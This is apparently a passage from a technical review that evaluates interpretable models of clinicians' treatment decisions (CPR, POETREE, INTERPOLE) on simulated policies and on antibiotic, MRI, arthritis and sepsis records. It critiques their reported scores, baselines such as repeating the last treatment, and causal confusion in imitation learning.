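These scores measure how well the models predict decisions, not whether their explanations are right. Pace and colleagues show the recovered tree in a figure but don't score it. In a related test of the same policy with 15 measurements, they added a penalty that pushes each fork to depend on fewer variables. The penalty lowered the accuracy of the full tree by 0.7% but raised that of the simplified tree, which is the one people read, by 5%.

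#### Why INTERPOLE did worse

The doctor's rule depends only on the time since the last positive test, which a belief about illness doesn't capture well. For example, the doctor treats a patient with one positive test followed by two negative ones, but not a patient with five positive tests followed by three negative ones. Five positive tests are much stronger evidence of illness than one, so a model that tracks only the probability of illness could easily rank the two patients the other way round.

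INTERPOLE could represent the rule exactly with four different conditions, defined by when the most recent positive test was: today, one step ago, two steps ago, and longer ago or never. Its belief would then always be certain, and a linear boundary could separate the last condition from the other three. But doctors would not call these conditions diagnoses, and an analyst would have to guess the rule before choosing them.

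The irrelevant measurements may also have hurt INTERPOLE's performance, because it needs a probability for every possible observation. If each of the ten had only two values, combining them with the test result would give 2,048 possible observations. Pace and colleagues attribute POETREE's success to both its weaker assumptions and its ability to handle many measurements. Running the simulation again without the irrelevant measurements would help separate these two explanations.

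The task doesn't favour trees over local linear models either. After a positive test in the previous two steps, CPR could use an intercept of 5 and a coefficient of 0 on today's test. For all other histories, it could use an intercept of −5 and a coefficient of 10. With the test coded as 1 or 0, these models give the right decision more than 99% of the time.

### Fitting every method to every policy

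Deuschel and colleagues simulated policies with CPR's form, and Pace and colleagues simulated one that suits a recurrent tree. Each method did well, so its training procedure can recover a policy of the kind it assumes. A method could fail even that test, but we can't infer from a pass how well the method would perform on a doctor who thinks differently.

A crossed design would answer this by fitting every method to every kind of policy. The equations already determine what each model could represent with unlimited data:

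| Simulated doctor | CPR | POETREE | INTERPOLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's reading sets the coefficient on today's | yes | approximately, with many leaves | only with many extra conditions |
| Treats after a positive test in the last three steps | yes | yes | only with extra conditions |
| Treats if exactly one of today's two findings is present | no | yes | only with extra conditions |
| Acts on a belief updated by two tests today | approximately | approximately | yes |

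In the last row, CPR is not exact because it has to give each test the same effect whatever the other one shows, while under the true policy the second positive test raises the log-odds of treating by less than the first. Suppose the doctor starts out 80% sure of illness, a positive test multiplies the odds of illness by 4 and a negative test divides them by 4. The doctor's belief is then 0.20 after two negative tests, 0.80 after one of each and 0.98 after two positive ones. If the log-odds of treating are 10 times the belief minus 5, they are −3, 3 and 4.8 in these three cases. The first positive result therefore raises the log-odds by 6, and the second raises them by only 1.8.

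An experiment is still needed to measure the size of such errors with a realistic number of patients. It would also need a score that applies to every method, since trees and belief models have no coefficients on today's measurements. One option is to change one measurement or past decision for each simulated patient and compare the change in the model's predicted probability with the change in the true probability. The design should include measurements that are correlated from day to day, and a logistic regression with product terms as a simple global model for comparison. The conclusion that local models are often sufficient would gain most support if CPR stayed close to the true policy for doctors whose policies it can only approximate.

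Ger, Nachmani and colleagues (2024) used part of such a design to study models of learning from reward. They simulated choices with parameters that were constant, changed abruptly or changed gradually. They then fitted a model with constant parameters, a Bayesian model and two versions of a recurrent network that estimates the parameters to each set of choices. This tests what happens when a method assumes the wrong kind of change over time, although all the simulated choices come from the same family of learning rules.

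Recent benchmarks of local explanations for time series also have known answers, but they test whether a method identifies the important features rather than whether it recovers a policy. Baer's (2026) software, *xaitimesynth*, inserts a distinctive pattern into a background signal and records its position. An attribution method scores well if it gives high importance to the time points where the pattern is. Baer notes that each study currently builds its own synthetic data from scratch. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) uses the same kind of data, deliberately limited to one continuous pattern per series. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) covers time series, images and tables, and defines a feature's true importance by the effect of intervening on it.

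An explanation of a treatment policy should show how the important information affects decisions, as well as where it is. If yesterday's antibiotics matter, any explanation that highlights them would get a perfect score on a benchmark of this kind. The benchmark would not test whether the antibiotics raised the chance of another dose for everyone (a shift in the intercept) or changed the weight of today's temperature (a change in a coefficient).

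*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) also checks the size and shape of effects. It generates series with daily, weekly and yearly cycles and computes the correct SHAP values from the generating process. The forecasting model's explanations were mostly close to these values, but they understated the importance of the month. The month's true effect rises and falls over the year, and the model captured this pattern with a much smaller swing.

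The problem of favourable test data also appears outside policy learning. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) tests its method on a benchmark that "instantiates the structural assumptions" of that method, so the data contain something for each part of the model to detect. The simulated series have four variables, and a coin toss decides whether each one contains a driver of the future values. The researchers can therefore score the explanations without altering any inputs, but the scores apply to data with the structure the method assumes.

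## Hospital and clinic records: what the fitted models found

Researchers can't check a policy fitted to hospital records against the true one, so they test how well it predicts decisions outside its training data. CPR, POETREE and INTERPOLE have all been tested on decisions about antibiotic prescriptions in intensive care and about MRI scans in a study of Alzheimer's disease.

### The two tasks

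The antibiotics task uses 4,195 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III. Deuschel and colleagues excluded stays shorter than three days and patients with missing measurements or gaps between days, so their results may not apply to people who died or left intensive care quickly.

The MRI task uses records from ADNI, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a research project whose participants have visits about every six months. The 1,605 patients had at least two visits each and a median of three. To predict whether a patient gets a scan, the models use a dementia rating (normal, questionable impairment or severe dementia) and the hippocampus size from the previous visit's scan (below average, average, above average or no scan). These two inputs have only 12 possible combinations per visit.

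The table shows the AUROC of each model on data outside its training set.

| Model | Antibiotics | MRI scans | Origin of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.57 | 0.66 | CPR paper's own runs |
| INTERPOLE | 0.65 | 0.60 or 0.44 | earlier papers |
| POETREE | 0.68 | 0.62 | earlier paper |
| CPR | 0.82 | 0.72 | CPR paper's own runs |
| CPR global | 0.79–0.80 | 0.72 | CPR paper's own runs |
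| Recurrent networks | 0.83–0.84 | 0.71–0.72 | CPR paper's own runs |

CPR comes within 0.02 of the recurrent networks on antibiotics and matches them on MRI scans. It beats logistic regression by a wide margin on antibiotics and a modest one on scans. Its Brier score is also lower than logistic regression's, at 0.14 compared with 0.20 on antibiotics, but only 0.15 compared with 0.16 on scans. The paper's abstract reports gains over earlier methods of 22% and 7.7%, but neither figure follows plainly from the table. CPR's 0.82 on antibiotics is about 21% above POETREE's 0.68, and its 0.72 on scans is about 9% above logistic regression's 0.66.

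### Scores from different pipelines

Deuschel and colleagues copied the INTERPOLE and POETREE scores from earlier papers instead of running those models on their own version of the data. All three research groups trained recurrent networks, and the results show how much scores can differ between papers. On antibiotics, the network of Pace and colleagues scored 0.67. The networks of Deuschel and colleagues scored 0.83 to 0.84, or 0.81 to 0.82 when they used the same eight measurements as Pace and colleagues. The same general type of model therefore scored at least 0.14 higher in one paper than in the other, a difference as large as the gap between POETREE and CPR. On MRI scans, a recurrent network scored 0.61 for Hüyük and colleagues, 0.59 for Pace and colleagues and 0.71 to 0.72 for Deuschel and colleagues.

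One way to allow for this is to compare each model with the recurrent network in its own paper. POETREE beat its network by 0.01 on antibiotics and 0.03 on scans. CPR was 0.01 to 0.02 below its networks on antibiotics and about equal to them on scans. By this comparison, CPR has no clear advantage over POETREE. But a poorly trained network is easy to beat, so only a rerun of both models on the same data would show which predicts better.

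INTERPOLE's two MRI scores are another reason for caution. Hüyük and colleagues reported 0.60 for their own model. When Pace and colleagues ran it on almost the same number of patients, it scored 0.44, which is worse than guessing. The standard error was 0.04 in both papers, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The models in the table also received different inputs. CPR's encoder receives every past decision, and the recurrent networks of Deuschel and colleagues receive the previous day's decision along with the current measurements. POETREE's history vector depends on which leaf the patient reached, not on what the doctor then did, so on the antibiotics task it has no direct record of whether the patient got the drug yesterday. This matters less on the MRI task, where "no scan" is one of the possible outcomes of the previous visit. The missing record can't fully explain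 the gap between the papers, though, because Pace and colleagues describe recurrent networks as taking past actions as input too, and theirs still scored only 0.67.

The way Deuschel and colleagues split their data may have raised their scores a little. For each of ten runs, they drew a bootstrap sample and divided it into training, validation and test sets. If the samples contained some patients more than once, as bootstrap samples normally do, about half of the test patients would have had an exact copy in the training set, which would favour models flexible enough to memorise cases. The paper gives its eight-measurement scores without error margins, so they may come from a single split. They are slightly lower, at 0.79 to 0.80 for CPR, which could be due to a lack of repeated patients or to the extra measurement. Even these scores are well above POETREE's 0.68.

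The table favors POETREE by giving the MRI score of its full tree, 0.62, rather than the 0.59 scored by the simplified tree that people read. CPR's scores come from the same coefficients that readers see.

### What the antibiotics coefficients show

Deuschel and colleagues plotted every set of coefficients on a two-dimensional map that places similar sets close together, and found three clusters. The first contains the sets from day one, when all patients have the same coefficients. In the second, 99.8% of the sets belong to patients who got antibiotics the day before, and in the third, 99.3% belong to patients who did not.

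The intercept differs most between these clusters. It is positive after a day with antibiotics and negative after a day without, so a patient with average measurements will probably get the same decision as the day before. Deuschel and colleagues note that this fits medical protocols, which rarely recommend courses shorter than five days.

They also sorted 2,938 patients into five groups by how their coefficients changed over the first four days. Doctors treated 1,707 of these patients throughout and 384 not at all. Another 232 got antibiotics on the first two days only, 240 on the first day only, and 375 followed other patterns. The two groups whose treatment stopped early are useful for seeing how far back the encoder's memory goes:

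| | Treated on days one and two | Treated on day one only |
|---|---|---|
| Day two | coefficients similar in both groups | coefficients similar in both groups |
| Day three | coefficients typical after treatment | coefficients typical after no treatment |
| Day four | coefficients similar in both groups | coefficients similar in both groups |

By day four, it apparently makes little difference whether the antibiotics stopped after one day or two. The coefficients seem to depend mainly on the previous day's decision. If so, three sets of coefficients (one for the first day, one for patients treated the day before, and one for everyone else) might describe the hospital's decisions nearly as well as the about 25,000 sets that CPR can produce.

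Deuschel and colleagues came close to testing this. They fitted two ordinary logistic regressions to the second day's records, one for patients who had received antibiotics the day before and one for those who hadn't. The coefficients looked like averages of the CPR coefficients in the matching clusters. They do not report an AUROC for this pair of regressions over all patients, so we don't know how much the remaining variation in CPR's coefficients adds to predictive performance.

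Among the measurements, creatinine and potassium have the coefficients that vary most. High creatinine makes another dose less likely for patients already on antibiotics, while high potassium makes doctors more likely to start antibiotics for patients who are not on them. The coefficient for temperature also changes once treatment has begun. Deuschel and colleagues interpret these changes to mean that doctors look for signs of infection before treatment and, once it has begun, also watch for side effects such as kidney damage.

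### Evidence for the clinical interpretation

The creatinine finding has a plausible explanation, since some antibiotics harm the kidneys. But the records don't include doctors' reasons for their decisions. Doctors may have stopped the drug because a test came back negative or the patient had finished the course, and creatinine may have been high for some other reason. Fitting the model separately for different antibiotics would help test whether doctors stop treatment to protect the kidneys. If they do, the creatinine coefficient should be most negative for drugs known to cause kidney damage, such as gentamicin.

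The support for the potassium finding is more indirect. Deuschel and colleagues cite research linking infections to low sodium and note that potassium competes with sodium in the body, but sodium is not among the seven measurements. Failing kidneys also retain potassium, so a high value may simply mean that a patient is very ill, and doctors may be quicker to treat very ill patients for a suspected infection.

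Pace and colleagues found that temperature and white blood cell count drove the antibiotic decisions in their tree, and they note that abnormally high and abnormally low counts are both clinical signs of infection. CPR can't represent such a two-sided effect for a given history, so its coefficient could be close to zero even though doctors pay close attention to the count. This restriction could partly explain CPR's emphasis on creatinine and potassium. Adding the square of the white cell count to the local models would show whether it does.

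The error bars in the paper's coefficient plots show how much the coefficients vary between patients in the same group. They don't show how much a coefficient would change if the researchers retrained the model on a different sample. A bar could be short because all patients in the group have nearly the same coefficient, even if that coefficient is badly estimated.

Deuschel and colleagues support their interpretation with medical literature, but not with doctors' notes, interviews or records from a second hospital. Matsson and colleagues later reran CPR on the MRI task but not on the antibiotics task, so their results can't confirm the findings about creatinine or potassium.

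### Two very small groups

Deuschel and colleagues argue that CPR can describe unusual patients whom a pooled model would miss. For example, doctors stopped antibiotics right after the initial prescription for one group with high creatinine, although other patients with the same treatment history would probably have received another dose. The coefficients CPR gives this group predict that further treatment is unlikely.

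This group makes up only seven observations in the training data. Each patient contributes up to six, so the seven could come from just two people. Because the model was trained on these cases, its fit shows that CPR is flexible enough to match them, but not that it would predict the next such patient correctly. The paper also says CPR identifies high creatinine as a severe risk factor for kidney failure. The model could not have learned this, because it predicts prescriptions and its training data do not include kidney failure as an outcome. At most, the model shows that doctors acted as if high creatinine were a reason to stop.

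The other example is patients under 20, with 44 observations in the training set, 12 in the validation set and 9 in the test set. Deuschel and colleagues compared CPR with a single logistic regression and with a pair of regressions split by the previous day's treatment, and CPR had the lowest average cross-entropy. But with nine test observations, one decision can change the average a lot. If a model gives a probability of 0.05 to what the doctor did, that decision alone adds 0.33 to the average, about half the average cross-entropy of a model that always predicts 0.5.

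The paper suggests that doctors prescribe antibiotics to young patients with more confidence because these patients have fewer other illnesses and stronger immune systems. But age is not among the seven measurements, and the antibiotics model gives all patients the same coefficients on the first day, so it has no direct information about age. If CPR does predict better for young patients, the difference must come from their measurements and treatment histories. A model that included age could test the paper's explanation, preferably with records from a hospital that treats more teenagers.

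### MRI scans

For MRI scans, Deuschel and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression for every distinct context at each visit, a comparison they did not report for antibiotics. Together these regressions scored 0.71, against 0.72 for CPR. Each visit can take only 12 forms, so there are few possible contexts, and sorting patients by context works almost as well as using a neural encoder. Deuschel and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder's access to the past adds little here, and that the recorded findings give only a limited view of how doctors decide.

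The separate regressions also scored 0.05 higher than the single one, but this may reflect the timing of visits rather than doctors weighing the findings differently in different contexts. Each visit has its own regression, so the visit number is in effect an extra input. ADNI is a research project with planned visits, and its schedule, rather than a doctor's judgement, may have determined some of the scans. Adding the visit number to the single logistic regression would show how much of the improvement comes from timing alone.

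#### Opposite effects, both plausible

In CPR's MRI model, a severe dementia rating at either of the first two visits makes a scan less likely. Deuschel and colleagues explain that the diagnosis is already fairly clear, so a scan would add little. They also compare two patients who both start with questionable impairment and an average hippocampus, and so have the same coefficients at the second visit. The records from that visit show a small hippocampus for one patient and an average one for the other. At the third visit, the patient with the small hippocampus has a lower intercept and is less likely to get a scan. They again explain that a small hippocampus already points to dementia.

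In POETREE's tree, a patient with a small hippocampus and questionable impairment does get another scan, which Pace and colleagues explain as monitoring the disease's progress. Both findings could be true, because POETREE's rule uses the latest scan result, whereas CPR's lower intercept depends on the result from one visit earlier. But if there are plausible explanations for a small hippocampus making a scan either more or less likely, having such an explanation is weak evidence that a fitted coefficient is right.

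#### Age and gender

When Deuschel and colleagues gave CPR the patients' age and gender, its AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.763. Age mainly changed the intercept and the coefficients on the dementia rating, while gender mainly changed the coefficients on hippocampal volume. Patients over 70 were less likely to get a scan than younger ones, and the difference grew with each visit.

This is the best evidence from the MRI data that a neural encoder can be useful. However, the paper gives no score for a logistic regression or a recurrent network that uses age and gender. The improvement may come entirely from the extra information, in which case a logistic regression with terms for age and gender would improve just as much. Deuschel and colleagues correctly say that separate regressions for each context can't handle a continuous variable such as age, but a single regression can do so easily, and including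 products such as age times dementia rating would let the effect of the rating change with age.

The gender effect may also come from how the researchers sorted the scans. Deuschel and colleagues reused Hüyük and colleagues' preprocessing code, which counted a hippocampus as average if its volume was within half a standard deviation of the population mean. Men have larger hippocampi on average, so a below-average volume is more unusual in a man than in a woman. Coefficients that depend on gender could be correcting for this difference, even if doctors apply the same standards to both.

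### Scans that doctors ordered late

Hüyük and colleagues and Pace and colleagues used their models both to describe typical practice and to look for mistakes. In INTERPOLE, a diagnosis counts as late if the doctor did not order a scan at a visit where the model gave a scan a probability above 50%, and a later scan made the diagnosis at least 90% certain. By this definition, 6.5% of patients had a late diagnosis. One of them was not scanned until the third visit, when the scan made the diagnosis nearly certain. Hüyük and colleagues say this diagnosis could have come 12 months earlier. They also estimate that 19% of scans may have been unnecessary, because no possible result would have changed the doctor's beliefs much.

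With POETREE, Pace and colleagues found that 6.7% of patients had a late scan. Late scans were more common among older patients, women and people with ApoE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease.

Two very different models give similar figures, which is somewhat reassuring, but both rely on the same records and measure lateness by departures from the fitted policy. Neither paper checks the flagged cases against an independent judgement of when a doctor should have ordered the scan. The models' AUROCs are also modest, around 0.6, so conclusions about individual patients should be treated with caution.

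The POETREE figures also suggest that the tree was overconfident. At 8.4% of all visits, the tree was at least 90% certain of a scan and the doctor did not order one. If its probabilities were accurate, no more than about a tenth of the visits with such a confident prediction would end without a scan. The tree would then have to be this confident at 84% or more of all visits. In that case its Brier score would be 0.12 at most:

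0.84 × 0.09 + 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.116

where 0.09 is the largest expected score for an accurate prediction of 90% or more, and 0.25 is the largest for any accurate prediction. The actual score was 0.18. Some of the visits that Pace and colleagues call anomalous are therefore probably ordinary decisions about which the tree was too sure.

### Recent data and the case for local models

Deuschel and colleagues draw their most general conclusion from CPR global, the version with an explicit term for every past measurement and decision. They examined its coefficients for the antibiotic decision at time step 4 and found that the most important factors were almost always the most recent observations. They describe this as "confirming the sufficiency and necessity of localized context-specific policies" for representing real behaviour.

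CPR global would tend to produce this pattern whatever the doctors did, because the setting α makes each past day count for less as time passes. Even if doctors gave the last four days equal weight, the fitted model would make the recent days look more important, because coefficients large enough to offset the discount after four days would be far too large after one. Deuschel and colleagues describe α as a rate of forgetting that the user chooses, but they don't include its value in their list of chosen settings. A fairer test would freely estimate a separate weight for each past day.

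Even if recent data do matter most, it doesn't follow that the explanation has to be local. Suppose every doctor in the hospital used the rule

log-odds of treating = −1.5 + 3 × (antibiotics yesterday) + 0.5 × (today's temperature)

The rule uses only recent data, but it is global because the same three numbers apply to every patient on every day. A local explanation is necessary only if the weights change from one history to another.

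CPR global's scores don't support the claim that local explanations are necessary either. CPR global reached 0.79 to 0.80 on antibiotics, compared with 0.82 for ordinary CPR, and the two scored the same on MRI scans. If CPR global is global, as Deuschel and colleagues say, then a global explanation predicts almost as well as a local one, so local explanations are not necessary. If it is local, because its coefficients also differ between patients, then comparing it with ordinary CPR can't show whether a global model would do worse.

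There is better evidence that context-specific linear models are enough. A recurrent network can model interactions among today's measurements, which CPR can't do for a given history. If doctors relied heavily on such interactions, the networks should have predicted antibiotic decisions clearly better than CPR, but their lead was only 0.01 to 0.02. The networks may have missed some weaker interactions because the training set had only about 2,900 patients. Still, a linear model for each history predicts these decisions from these seven measurements almost as well as the networks do.

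Showing that the coefficients have to change with the history would require the comparison described earlier, with a model whose coefficients are fixed but whose intercept depends on the history. The logistic regression in the table ignores the history, so its score of 0.57 shows only that the history matters.

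## Hospital and clinic records: how much of the fit is repetition of the last treatment

Doctors often continue a treatment for days or months, so the last treatment in a patient's history may be the best single predictor of the next one. A last-action baseline predicts the next decision from the previous decision alone. For a yes-or-no treatment, it consists of two probabilities of treatment, one for patients who got it last time and one for those who didn't.

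Suppose doctors treat half of all patients and repeat yesterday's decision 90% of the time, whatever the measurements. A baseline that uses only yesterday's decision predicts a 0.9 probability of treatment after treatment and 0.1 after no treatment. When a treated case is paired with an untreated one, the treated case has the higher prediction in 81% of pairs and ties in another 18%. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.90, although the baseline has no information about why doctors start or stop treatment. On days when the decision changes, its AUROC is 0, because every patient who starts treatment had a prediction of 0.1 and every patient who stops had 0.9.

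A model that correctly predicted half of these switches and otherwise repeated the last decision would have an AUROC of 0.95. When decisions persist this strongly, a gain of 0.05 can mean predicting half of the switches instead of none.

### Four clinical tasks

Matsson and colleagues included a last-action baseline in a comparison of four tasks. In two of them, visits were usually about six months apart. The other two were intensive-care tasks with a decision every four hours for up to 72 hours.

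| Decision | Patients | Options | Observations per step | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI scan for suspected Alzheimer's disease | 1,605 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Type of drug for rheumatoid arthritis | 4,391 | 8 | 33 | 5 |
| Fluids and vasopressors for sepsis | 20,932 | 25 | 18 | 13 |
| Fluids and sedatives for chronic lung disease | 7,977 | 25 | 37 | 18 |

They represented the patient's history in eight ways: the current observations, the last action, both of these, running totals of observations and treatments, all three together, all three plus one earlier step in full, all three plus two earlier steps in full, and the complete record. Logistic regressions, decision trees and a simple neural network used the first seven, and sequence models used the complete record.

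The researchers split each dataset five times, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. For each split they trained five versions of every model with randomly chosen settings and kept the one that did best on validation data. The table gives the average AUROC on the test data. With more than two options, AUROC is an average over several yes-or-no comparisons.

| Model and input | MRI scans | Arthritis | Sepsis | Lung disease |
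|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, current observations | 0.562 | 0.617 | 0.821 | 0.779 |
| Logistic regression, last action | 0.539 | 0.947 | 0.880 | 0.929 |
| Logistic regression, both | 0.568 | 0.956 | 0.913 | 0.940 |
| Logistic regression, both and running totals | 0.653 | 0.961 | 0.919 | 0.947 |
| POETREE, complete record | 0.628 | 0.900 | 0.770 | 0.819 |
| Prototype model, complete record | 0.667 | 0.962 | 0.949 | 0.962 |
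| Recurrent network, complete record | 0.680 | 0.968 | 0.957 | 0.965 |
| CPR, complete record | 0.687 | – | – | – |

In arthritis, predicting from the last drug alone gives a score of 0.947, and the recurrent network, which uses the whole record, scores only 0.021 higher. Once a logistic regression has the current observations, the last action and the running totals, adding earlier visits in full changes its score by at most 0.004 in any task. Matsson and colleagues conclude that simple summaries written by hand are competitive, and note that arthritis guidelines also rely on broad indicators rather than details of the patient's past.

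The score of a last-action baseline depends on the type of model. In the intensive-care tasks, the models take the last action as doses. In a logistic regression, the log-odds between any two options must change linearly with the dose, whereas a tree can follow the cut-offs between dose levels. A tree that uses only the last doses scores 0.906 in sepsis and 0.950 in lung disease. The lung disease score is higher than that of the logistic regression with all the summaries, so a last-action baseline from logistic regression can understate how much doctors repeat the last treatment.

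POETREE scored below the last-action baseline in all three tasks with more than two options, even though its input included past actions. Its score of 0.900 in arthritis would look excellent without the baseline for comparison. Matsson and colleagues tested the full soft trees because simplifying them for readers drastically reduced their performance.

### MRI scans and the number of visits

Repetition doesn't explain the MRI results, since the last action alone scores barely above guessing there. CPR had the highest average score of all the models on this task, though its 0.687 lies within the recurrent network's 95% confidence interval of 0.672 to 0.689. CPR's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 4.4 for the recurrent network. Matsson and colleagues independently ran the original code and confirmed that CPR matches a recurrent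 network on this task.

CPR's lead over logistic regression is harder to interpret. The logistic regression scored 0.653 with running totals, but only 0.565 with averages and 0.572 with maxima. In the other three tasks, this choice changed the score by less than 0.01.

A likely reason is that the totals reveal how many visits a patient has had. The numbers of visits rated as normal, questionable impairment and severe dementia add up to the visit number, which can't be worked out from averages or maxima. CPR's encoder can also count visits, so some of its advantage over simpler models may come from the study's schedule.

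### Switches, unstable patients and early decisions

An average over all decisions gives most weight to patients whose treatment stays the same. Matsson and colleagues therefore grouped sepsis patients by how quickly their NEWS2 score changed. NEWS2 is an early-warning score based on vital signs, and higher values mean a patient is more seriously ill. The table shows how far the AUROC of a logistic regression fell below that of the prototype model, in percent.

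| Input to logistic regression | Improving fast | Improving slowly | Worsening slowly | Worsening fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observations | 12.5 | 13.7 | 14.0 | 11.8 |
| Last action | 10.5 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Both | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Both, running totals and two earlier steps | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.1 |

For the slowly changing patients, a logistic regression that uses only the last action falls short of the prototype model by about half as much as one that uses only the current observations. For the other patients, whose treatment probably varies more, the last action is only slightly better than the current observations. With both, the logistic regression comes within 4% of the prototype model in every group.

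The last action also predicts treatment poorly in the early stages. Patients have no previous dose at the first step, so the researchers entered zero for every sepsis patient, and the baseline gives all of them the same prediction. Its performance improves later, perhaps because patients stabilise and doctors repeat the previous dose. Matsson and colleagues suggest building models that depend explicitly on the stage of treatment.

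*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* tested one such model on 1,565 arthritis patients. An ordinary decision tree scored 0.920 and a recurrent network 0.918. Using separate trees for whether to switch and what to switch to raised the tree's score to 0.928, and adding another tree for the first decision raised it to 0.949. The same changes did not improve the score in sepsis, where doctors adjust doses continuously and rarely face a clear choice between keeping a treatment and switching.

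Matsson and colleagues needed trees of about 30 leaves to predict arthritis switches. These trees used the current observations, the last drug and the running totals. A tree given only the last drug can't have more than 5 to 10 leaves. A logistic regression on the current observations and the last drug mostly predicted the same new drug as the recurrent network. Its errors were mostly on rarer treatments, which it confused with more common ones.

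Even when patients switch treatments, the last drug helps predict the next one, because some changes are more common than others. In the trees from *Pragmatic Policy Development*, patients who had been taking a TNF inhibitor (a drug that blocks an inflammatory protein) on its own were likely to move to a combination that included one. But the trees also put many patients in a group where the chance of any switch was below 7%, so a model that never predicts a switch would be right more than 93% of the time for these patients.

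Testing a model only on switches has a drawback, because nobody knows in advance which visits will involve a switch. For a yes-or-no treatment, an analyst can instead score patients on treatment separately from those off it. Within each group, the last-action baseline gives everyone the same prediction, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Any higher score reflects information about who stops or starts treatment.

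### Evaluating a new policy

Errors in predicting treatment switches matter more when an analyst uses the model to estimate how well a new policy would work. Importance sampling divides by the modelled probability of every treatment a patient received, so small errors multiply over time. Over ten decisions, the product of the inverse probabilities is 2.9 if a model gives each decision a probability of 0.9, but 9.3 if a coarser model gives each one 0.8.

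Matsson and colleagues computed these products over ten stages of arthritis treatment. The products grew much faster for logistic regressions that used only the last drug, or the last drug and current observations, than for models that used a fuller history. Larger products make the estimate of a new policy's value more variable.

The estimate can also be wrong on average. Suppose doctors change the drug in half of arthritis flare-ups, and the new policy always changes it. The correct weight for a patient whose drug changed is 1 / 0.5 = 2. A last-action model that gives every change a probability of 5% would use a weight of 1 / 0.05 = 20. Patients who switched during a flare-up would then count ten times as much as they should, even if the model had an excellent AUROC.

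### The antibiotics task

CPR's published results allow a rough estimate of how often doctors repeated the last treatment in the antibiotics data. Deuschel and colleagues formed patient groups from CPR's coefficients. In these groups, 1,707 patients got antibiotics throughout and 384 never got them, so treatment hardly changed over four days for 2,091 of 2,938 patients, or about 71%.

From the same counts, we can estimate that doctors repeated the previous day's decision about 82% to 90% of the time. Each patient had three opportunities to change treatment, or 8,814 in total. The 472 patients who got antibiotics on only the first day or the first two days changed once, and the 375 who followed other patterns changed one to three times, for a total of 847 to 1,597 changes.

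These figures are approximate because the groups are clusters of coefficients, and some patients may not have followed their group's typical pattern. The coefficients for day four also depend only on decisions up to day three. The 2,938 patients counted are about 70% of the 4,195 total, which suggests that the counts come from the training set.

With the same assumptions, we can estimate how well yesterday's decision alone would predict treatment on days two to four. In the four groups with a known pattern, doctors treated patients 5,353 times, always after treatment the day before. They withheld treatment 2,336 times, of which 472 came the day after treatment. The AUROC of yesterday's decision is then

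1 − ½ × 472 / 2,336 = 0.90

Including the other 375 patients gives a value between about 0.77 and 0.89, depending on their patterns. CPR's score of 0.82 falls inside this range, although that score may also cover the first day, when there is no earlier decision to repeat. The published results therefore don't show that CPR predicts antibiotic decisions better than simply repeating the previous day's prescription.

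Deuschel and colleagues did not publish a last-action baseline. Their logistic regression, which scored 0.57, almost certainly didn't use the previous prescription either. Neither the paper nor the code's README lists that model's inputs, though the README names the script for the antibiotics runs. But Deuschel and colleagues describe the task as prediction from seven measurements, write that global policies "ignore context", and mention the previous decision as an input only for CPR and the recurrent networks. A model given the previous prescription would also probably have scored above 0.57 if doctors repeated more than four-fifths of their decisions.

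The model that scored 0.82 thus had the previous prescription as an input, while the one that scored 0.57 did not. For arthritis, adding the last drug to a logistic regression on current observations raised its score from 0.617 to 0.956 without any local coefficients.

A logistic regression on the seven measurements and yesterday's prescription, with nine parameters, would be a fairer comparison for CPR. Adding the product of yesterday's prescription with each measurement brings the total to 16 and lets every coefficient differ between patients who are on antibiotics and those who aren't. If CPR still predicted better, especially within each group, the earlier history would have to matter as well.

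### Copycats and causal confusion

Researchers who train robots and self-driving cars by imitation call the same problem causal confusion. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a network that learns to drive from images that include a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the human driver brakes. The network can match the recorded braking closely by braking when the light is on, but on the road it fails to brake for pedestrians, because the light comes on only after the driver brakes.

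To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of imitators in several control tasks and video games. In the game Pong, the imitators with this extra information predicted held-out expert moves better but played worse. The researchers also cite an earlier study of simulated driving in the game Grand Theft Auto V:

| | With the car's past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
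| Error on held-out human driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The model with access to the past looked better by the usual test and drove much worse.

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), Wen, Lin and colleagues trace many such failures to policies that copy the expert's last action. When a car waits at a red light and then drives off, a policy that always repeats the previous action is right at every moment except when the light turns green, but a car with this policy would never move. Wen, Lin and colleagues expect the problem when an expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and a model can easily recover past actions from its inputs. Antibiotic prescriptions meet the first condition, and CPR meets the second because its encoder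 receives past decisions directly.

Wen and colleagues measured copying by training a separate network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. In all six of their simulated robot tasks, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For a one-legged hopping robot, the prediction error for the imitator was one-eighth of that for the expert. Some imitators of a running robot never started to move.

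The last action helps to predict the right next action, so an imitator should not discard all information about it. Wen and colleagues trained the imitator to discard only the information about the last action that the next action does not share, which improved performance in a variety of tasks. Villasevil (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Robot Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, did almost the reverse and trained robots to predict past actions along with future ones. This tripled the policies' success on tasks that required a long memory.

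Longer histories can also be necessary. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) studies tasks in which the expert has information that the imitator can only infer gradually from observations. A doctor who has examined a patient has the same advantage over a model given only seven measurements.

#### Does this matter for describing doctors?

CPR does not treat anyone, so its errors don't affect the records researchers test it on. De Haan and colleagues note that a model can rely on the wrong cause without harm as long as the training and test data come from the same distribution. *CIVIL* (2025) makes the same point with a robot that learns to find a cup by looking at the bowl beside it, and fails when someone moves the bowl.

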